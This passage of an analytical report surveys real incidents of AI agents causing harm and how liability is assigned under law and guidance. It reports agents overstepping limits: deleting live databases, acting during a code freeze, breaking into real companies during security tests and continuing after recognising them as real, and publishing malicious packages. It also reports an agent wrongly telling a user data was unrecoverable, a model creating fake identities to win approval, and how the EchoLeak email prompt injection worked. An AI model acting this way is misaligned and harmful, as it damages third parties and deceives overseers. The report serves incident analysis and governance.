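Most other incidents are much less well documented in public than OpenAI's. The public record is usually a company's statement, a customer's social media posts or a newspaper report based on unnamed employees. These sources can show what an agent did, but often not why, and the company involved may have a commercial reason to prefer one explanation.

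### Two attacks in 2025

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private data out, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft treated this as a fault in its own product, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

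In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records, and the attackers used the tokens to copy those records. Google's security researchers estimated that the attack may have affected more than 700 organizations. Anyone holding a token could use it, so the attackers did not need to trick the agent's model. A company that tests its agents only for prompt injection would miss this risk, which comes from the agent's standing permission to access customers' data.

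Prompt injection attempts seem to be increasing. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and by May they approached 1 percent of the prompts it observed (cited in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). These figures count attempts that a product caught, so they don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

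### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing.

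The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself. Lemkin said afterward that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to SFist (2025), offered Lemkin a refund. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation of databases suggests that the freeze had depended largely on the model following instructions. With separate databases, an agent that fails to follow an instruction still cannot reach the live data.

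A deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, did more lasting damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that an agent working in a test environment ran into a login problem. The agent then sent a command to the live system, hosted by Railway, and erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental companies lost access to reservations and payment records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, so some data was permanently lost.

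Nobody could have interrupted the agent in nine seconds, so relying on someone to step in when something went wrong would not have helped. The damage was possible only because the agent had access to a credential that could delete both the data and the backups.

At least four companies had some control over the outcome. PocketOS decided where to keep its credentials and backups, the maker of the coding tool Cursor designed the agent's approval settings, Anthropic trained the underlying Claude model, and Railway determined what a single command could erase. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, confused two of these roles by describing Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but another company makes Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model. PocketOS's founder blamed a wider tendency of companies to connect agents to live systems faster than they build safeguards.

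Such accidents also happen outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

### Amazon's outage and the meaning of user error

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, had a 13-hour outage in one region in mainland China. According to a Financial Times report summarized by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

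Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon said the claim that this incident affected its cloud division was entirely false, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

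The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the main facts, since Amazon's statement does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro selected this action, and excessive access made it possible. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorization by default and that users configure what it may do.

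But "user error" does not fully explain the incident. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon required peer review for access to live systems only afterward. Managers set that kind of rule, not individual engineers, so managers bear some of the responsibility.

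Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that does not blame the product. In this case Amazon was the user, deployer and provider, so blaming the user only moved the fault within the company. If the same thing happened to a customer, that argument would leave the customer with the loss.

### Advice from an agent at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee who acted on the advice exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers not authorized to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reported that the exposure lasted about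 two hours. Meta said that the data had not leaked outside the company.

Narrower permissions for the agent might not have prevented this, because a person with wider access made the change. The agent's unapproved post was the first failure, but asking for approval might not have helped either, since the colleague would have had to recognize that the advice was wrong. A check on the change to data access, whoever proposed it, would have been more useful.

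Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". That statement describes the damage but leaves open how to divide the blame among the employee who acted on the advice, the colleague who used the agent and the team that let the agent post.

### Intrusions during safety tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Testers had asked the models to break into a made-up company's systems and find a hidden piece of text, and had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied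 the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The made-up company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking logins and reaching several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

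An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but it stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three. It also warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and each model did face a different situation.

Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had noticed an intrusion. Another organization's agents can therefore harm a company that runs none itself, and the company may learn of it only if that organization checks its own logs and gets in touch.

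On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar case, in which its model exploited a security flaw at another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the same firm as in the previous case.

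The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes one case in which an Anthropic model created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry-wide pattern. The later cases make it less likely that the incidents were isolated mistakes. But Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, ran without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

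### A disputed intrusion in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research accessed public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports this account, which the Australian government published in September. The prime minister said the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks after its requests were repeatedly refused.

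*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes a review of archived versions of the website, which found that the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have only followed the site's directions. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" but did not identify the actions. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

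If the address was open, this would explain how the agent got the files, but not settle whether it should have continued after repeated refusals. That question could be resolved with a log showing the order of the agent's requests. Without one, the public has to choose between two incomplete accounts.

### Whom the companies blamed

The table gives the property that seems to have mattered most in each incident. That choice is a judgment.

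| Incident | Type | Property that mattered most | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Attack, demonstrated by researchers | Permission to read private data alongside outsiders' email | A flaw in its own product |
| Salesloft Drift | Attack | Standing permissions | Attackers who had stolen tokens |
| Replit | Accident | Permission to change live data | Its own product |
| PocketOS | Accident | Permission to delete data and backups | The industry's haste in connecting agents |
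| Amazon | Accident | Autonomy, combined with excessive access | User error |
| Meta, internal agent | Accident | Autonomy in posting advice | Not settled by its statement to The Information |
| Anthropic, tests | Accident | Autonomy, with open internet access | Mainly operational failures |
| Meta, test | Accident | Autonomy, with open internet access | Its testing contractor |

Companies' statements about blame do not reliably follow from the technical cause of an incident. At both Replit and Amazon, an agent could delete something it should not have been able to touch. Replit's chief executive accepted that the product was at fault, while Amazon blamed its users. Anthropic and Meta used the same contractor and reported the same kind of mistake, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

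In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected the contractor explanation and called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The office asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

Persistent memory is not the main property in any row. This is only weak evidence that memory is safe, because a loss caused by an old note would probably look like an ordinary mistake unless somebody traced it to the note.

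### 188 accidents without an attacker

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells products for securing data and AI agents. They began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident databases, news reports and users' complaints. Using Claude Opus 4.7 and manual review, they identified 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

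| Kind of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls or bypassed limits | 59 |
| Interrupted services or physical disruption | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or false test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial losses | 19 |

These numbers add up to 218, so they cannot be a simple breakdown of the 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, or the categories may include cases with an attacker. The table therefore shows the range of accidents more reliably than the share of each kind.

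Three agents stuck in loops each ran up bills of $47,000, one by making 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend. In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly all the available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into another trading account. A spending limit would have limited the losses from the loops, but preventing the transfer required restricting which accounts the agent could access.

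The collection also includes cases that fit the subject less well, such as robotaxis that froze in traffic and a Sears customer service system whose records were exposed through a publicly accessible database. The same records could have leaked if people had written all of the replies. Several other examples are based on complaints that users posted about Claude Code.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents. However, more use can produce more accidents even if agents become safer, and journalists and users may also have become more likely to report accidents. The researchers acknowledge that their collection favors dramatic public cases, and that companies may never disclose a leaked password or an agent that gave itself extra access.

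Halamish and Tokarev's first recommendation is to require explicit approval before any irreversible action, which they say would cover most of the 65 deletions. Approval only helps if the approver notices the danger, and in Anthropic's experiment 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Separate backups that the agent cannot delete allow data to be restored even if the approver misses the danger.

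### What organizations report in surveys

Surveys include companies whose incidents never became public. The figures below come from Cequence Security, Arkose Labs and Illumio, which all sell security products. Illumio probably commissioned the October survey, since one of its executives explained the results.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, September 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Agents have acted outside their intended scope | 65% |
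| October 2026, with commentary from Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | They let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| The same October survey | The same | They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Arkose Labs, February 2026 | 300 enterprise leaders | They are very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident | 26% |

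*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29 percent of respondents described a measurable impact on their organization, while 35.6 percent had caught a near-miss before any material harm. These add up to about 65 percent, so the headline figure probably includes the near-misses. "Outside their intended scope" could also cover anything from opening an irrelevant file to deleting a database. The 29 percent is a better guide to harm, although each respondent decided what counted as an impact.

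*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of companies now let AI do some things that needed a person's approval a year earlier. This does not mean that their agents generally act without approval. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking.

If 70 percent have relaxed approval and 51 percent cannot audit every action, between 21 and 51 percent fall into both groups. The wording of the audit question mattered a lot, since 84 percent said they had visibility into how AI systems accessed their data.

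The 26 percent figure measures confidence, and the confident respondents may never have had to prove anything. Those who were only fairly confident might be able to provide proof if they had to. In the same survey, 97 percent expected a serious security or fraud incident involving an agent within a year. Stojan describes the survey in an article that VentureBeat labels as contributor content. The 97 percent figure is a forecast, and it is commercially useful to a company that sells protection.

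Surveys also disagree on how common it is for agents to share credentials. In the September survey, 3 percent said that agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. Stojan cites a June note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, according to which 43 percent used shared service accounts for agents and 31 percent let agents use a person's identity. The September survey probably asked for one overall policy, and a company with a good policy can still have a few agents on shared accounts. The alliance's note draws on several vendors' surveys and is labeled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

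### Where incidents and surveys agree

The incidents and surveys both suggest that companies give agents more access than they realize. In the September survey, 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7 percent limited agents to the least privilege their tasks required. Replit, PocketOS and Amazon each learned through an accident that their agents had more access than they had realized.

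The surveys also consistently show that companies respond too slowly. In the September survey, about a third of respondents could automatically contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, which would still have been too late at PocketOS. Another 54.5 percent needed hours and manual work.

Just over 46 percent could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, which makes incidents harder to investigate. In the Australian dispute, such a record exists but remains private, so outsiders cannot tell whether an intrusion occurred.

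This agreement is weaker evidence because the sources are not independent. Security companies publish many of the surveys and collect some of the incidents, and executives who answer a survey have read about the same accidents as everyone else.

### Why there is no rate of harm per agent

Cyera counted 188 accidents but not the agents that ran without one, so its data can't be used to estimate the risk per agent. No one knows how many accidents it missed, either. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest disclosers, may be investigating tens of thousands of breaches by their own agents. If that is roughly right, public collections contain only a tiny fraction of the total.

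Surveys count organizations, so their results don't show how often individual agents act out of scope. If 65 percent of organizations have had at least one agent do so, each runs n agents, and every agent has the same independent chance p of acting out of scope, then 1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.65. With 5 agents per organization, p is about 19 percent. With 50 agents it is about 2 percent, and with 500 it is about 0.2 percent. The same survey result is therefore compatible with rates per agent that differ by a factor of about 90.

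Organizations often could not say how many agents they ran, since 47 percent of the September respondents had no reliable inventory of them. Random sampling, as in a government business survey, would reduce the bias in who answers. Calculating an incident rate would also require asking how many agents each company ran, for how long, and how many incidents caused a defined kind of harm.

Anthropic's review of its tests found intrusions into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Because this rate comes from hacking exercises and counts only such intrusions, a manufacturer cannot use it to estimate how often its invoice assistant will pay the wrong account.

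## Who is answerable under law and official guidance

When the invoice assistant pays the wrong account, somebody has to bear the loss, and several people and companies contributed to it. The clerk set the task, the head of accounts granted the permissions, one company built the agent and another trained its model. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for a similar problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

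Thompson would judge each person by whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely, arguing that the common practices of blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole distort the idea of responsibility. Both of Thompson's tests allow certain excuses. For example, the head of accounts might say they did not know an email could redirect a payment, but that excuse is weak if the vendor had warned of this.

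In practice, blame often falls on the person operating the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology instead of a person.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading the operators used was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that blame only them.

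A clerk who approves a fraudulent payment is in a similar position, since most people in Anthropic's experiment approved even a clearly dangerous command. Her approval helped cause the loss, but that is a poor reason to blame her if the screen did not show that the account number had changed.

### Deployer, provider or both

The simplest rule is that the deployer answers for whatever its agent does. The manufacturer chose to use an agent, gave it access to money and benefits from its work. An unpaid supplier knows whom to approach without finding out which model the company uses. The manufacturer can also prevent many losses, for example by allowing payments only to accounts already on file. However, it cannot repair the model. If the same hidden instruction works on the same model at a thousand companies and each bears its own loss, the provider has little reason beyond its reputation to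 fix the weakness.

One argument for holding the provider responsible is that it can fix a fault once for all its customers and knows more than they do about how often its model fails. But it does not control what each customer connects to the model, such as the credential that let an agent erase PocketOS's backups. If the provider had to pay for every such loss, it would in effect be insuring careless customers, and careful ones would share the cost through higher prices.

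Dividing responsibility according to control avoids both problems. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as work, and they draw on two ideas from management. A manager's span of control is the number of workers the manager can oversee effectively, and companies need to establish the equivalent number for agents. A subordinate's zone of indifference is the range of orders the subordinate carries out without questioning them. Each agent in a long chain may pass on a harmful request without questioning it, so much of the control lies with the people who designed the chain.

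The main objection is that this brings back the problem of many hands. An unpaid supplier would have to work out who controlled what, using logs that belong to the companies it is suing, while each company blamed the others. A workable compromise is for the deployer to compensate outsiders first and then recover a share from the vendor or provider. This is fair only if the deployer's contracts allow that recovery.

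### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price. But a page linked from the chatbot's answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

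Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

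This decision does not bind the courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate but does not make it liable for every error. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore win a similar case. The tribunal also refused to treat software as a separate legal entity that answers for itself, and this is the part of the decision most likely to carry over to an invoice assistant.

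### Workday as an employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, the alleged agent is Workday, the company that supplied the software, and not the software itself. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf.

A vendor that takes over part of an employer's hiring may be directly liable for discrimination. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that US law against employment discrimination defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, and he sued Workday but none of the employers.

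In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed claims that the software had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025, she let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, so this may be the largest such action.

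In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California employment law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on its customers' liability. Under California law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the federal age claims. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

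The hardest legal question is whether employers have enough control over Workday for it to be their agent. A legal agent works subject to its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them in operation, so Workday could claim that it is an independent contractor. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if an employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch off features, audit results and overrule a rejection. Chang would not count vendors as agents if they merely supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

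The law firm Smith Gambrell Russell warns in *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* that the case raises the chance of joint liability and of disputes between vendors and employers over who should reimburse whom. But Mobley's federal claims depend on the wording of employment statutes, so a win for him would not automatically make an invoice vendor liable for a bad payment.

### California bars one defense

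Under California's AB 316, a company cannot defend itself in court by saying that the AI acted on its own. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. That could include the organization deploying the agent, the agent vendor and the model provider.

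AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new kind of claim. Someone who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant failed to use ordinary care, which is California's general rule as described in the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that others were partly at fault.

Lawsuits over agents may therefore depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. A vendor could hardly claim in December 2026 that it did not foresee prompt injection, because national agencies have published warnings about it. It would have a better argument if its agent had done something that no test or earlier incident had suggested. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July intrusion, OpenAI could argue that it did not foresee an attack on another company. The alerts its staff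 received in May and June would then be important evidence.

### European law and its start dates

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary invoice assistant probably falls outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what a deployer of a high-risk system must do, including:

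- Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.
- Suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if there is reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it.
- Keep the logs that the system generates, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them.

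A company needs more than an organizational chart to prove that someone oversees a system, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Some advice for companies, including IAPP's, still gives the old date of August 2026.

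A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and it is not obvious which replacements will count as significant changes.

The AI Act relies on regulators and fines, so a person who wants compensation has to look to other law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability to software, which means an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

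Even that can be difficult when the product is an AI agent. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts may presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order a company to present evidence in an understandable form, which could help someone whose case depends on the company's runtime log.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary gives the original wording, "after 9 December", but Reed Smith reports that this was corrected to "after December 8". Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also gives the corrected date.

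A bigger problem is that a directive generally gives one private party no claim against another until a country writes it into national law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve more of the 27 member states had published drafts, and the other twelve had not. People's rights may therefore depend on where they live on the first day the rules apply.

The directive also compensates only natural persons, not companies. If a defective agent destroyed a person's private photographs, that person might have a claim, but a manufacturer that lost $4,200 would not.

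### A draft law in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law by December 4. One, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

In the invoice case, such a rule could move some of the risk to the model provider. The unpaid supplier might count as a third party, but the manufacturer might not, because it chose to use the model. Nobody can rely on the draft in court, and its wording could change before Congress votes.

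### What official guidance asks for

Guidance is not law, but a court that has to decide whether a company took reasonable care may consider what official agencies had advised.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before companies used agents widely. The framework recommends that organizations document who is responsible for managing AI risks and keep an inventory of their AI systems. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of agents. The paper set no requirements, but NIST used it to request comments on how to identify agents, limit their permissions and link their recorded actions to the people who authorized them.

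Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary but more direct. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start, allocate responsibility among the people involved, decide which steps need human approval, and monitor agents once they are in use.

National cybersecurity agencies concentrate on limiting damage. The UK's agency, for example, advises lowering a model's privileges when it reads text from outsiders and keeping detailed logs.

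Industry advice is more specific about ownership. Stojan summarizes a Cloud Security Alliance note that recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner and a business purpose. The note also recommends narrow credentials that expire quickly and an audit trail that shows both the user and the agent. Jai Dargan, who heads the identity company Hydden, says companies built their identity tools around events such as hiring, so an agent that exists for one minute will not appear in a quarterly review.

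Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations for a report on adopting AI. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes the report's advice to start with human approval and expand an agent's autonomy only once it has proved reliable, "like probation for a new hire". Security limits should sit outside the agent, because it may misread or work around rules built into it.

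AWS sells AI services, so it has an interest in companies adopting more agents. But its interviews suggest that some organizations still use reviews designed for six-month projects on work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. An agent set up without approval may have no recorded owner, so slow reviews can weaken accountability.

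### The invoice case, party by party

Suppose the manufacturer owes its packaging supplier $4,200. A fraudster sends an email that appears to come from the supplier, containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The assistant pays the fraudster, and the supplier still wants its money. The answers below follow general principles in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, though local rules differ.

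**The user.** Under well-settled law, employers generally answer to outsiders for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, so the supplier would pursue the manufacturer, not the clerk. Whether the manufacturer could fairly discipline her is less clear, and depends on whether she approved the payment, what her screen showed and how much time she had to check it.

**The employer.** The manufacturer normally bears the loss first, because it still owes the supplier after paying a stranger. It is unlikely to escape that debt by blaming the assistant. The main uncertainty is the supplier's conduct. If the fraudster wrote from the supplier's real mailbox after the supplier had failed to secure it properly, a court might make the supplier bear some or all of the loss. Within the manufacturer, the head of accounts has the most to explain, because ordinary code could have limited payments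 to the account on file.

The manufacturer's claim against the agent vendor depends first on their contract. Many US states restrict negligence claims between contracting parties when the loss is purely financial, so the contract may decide the matter. If a negligence claim went ahead in California, the vendor could not argue as a defense that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could argue that the manufacturer had given the agent too much access.

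The law is unsettled on what reasonable care requires of a vendor when nobody can reliably prevent every prompt injection. A vendor would be in a weak position if its product let an email change where a payment goes without any further check. It would be in a stronger position if it had supplied such a check and the manufacturer had turned it off.

The **model provider's** liability is the least settled. The provider may have no contract with the manufacturer if the vendor bought access to the model. AB 316 would prevent the provider from blaming the model's autonomy, but neither *Moffatt* nor *Mobley* decides whether a provider is careless because its model followed a hidden instruction. The provider could argue that it had warned its customers and could not see what permissions they gave the agent. The manufacturer could reply that other models resisted such attacks much better in the public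 competitions.

The attacker who commits the fraud is clearly liable for the theft and has also committed a crime. However, it is difficult to find the attacker and recover the money.

An absent fraudster can also affect what the others pay. Suppose a court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the fraudster, 30 percent to the manufacturer and 20 percent to the vendor. The vendor owes $840 where each party pays only for its own share, but $2,940 where the law lets the manufacturer collect the fraudster's share from the vendor too.

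### Contract terms and insurance

A contract can settle in advance much of what the law leaves open between the manufacturer and the vendor. The vendor might offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses if the agent follows an outsider's instruction. But a cap on liability could remove most of the indemnity's value. If the cap equals a year's fees of $1,200, the manufacturer recovers at most $1,200 of its $4,200 loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Neither term binds the supplier, which did not sign the contract.

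Reed Smith advises companies to check which party must supply security updates and whether their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. The manufacturer would need access to the vendor's logs. Without them, it might be unable to prove that a hidden instruction, rather than one of its own settings, caused the payment. It could also ask for notice before the vendor changes the underlying model.

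Reed Smith also recommends reviewing insurance for product liability, cyber incidents and errors in technology services, especially the exclusions. Some fraud policies may pay only if a criminal deceived an employee, so the insurer could dispute a claim if the criminal deceived an AI agent instead. The manufacturer should get a written answer from its insurer about whether such a loss is covered before one occurs.

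How much the insurer pays also depends on the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. With a $5,000 deductible, the manufacturer would bear the whole $4,200 loss. If an agent made thirty fraudulent payments of $9,000 in one night, the total loss would be $270,000. The insurer would pay $265,000 if the policy counted the payments as one event, but only $120,000 if it applied the deductible to each payment.
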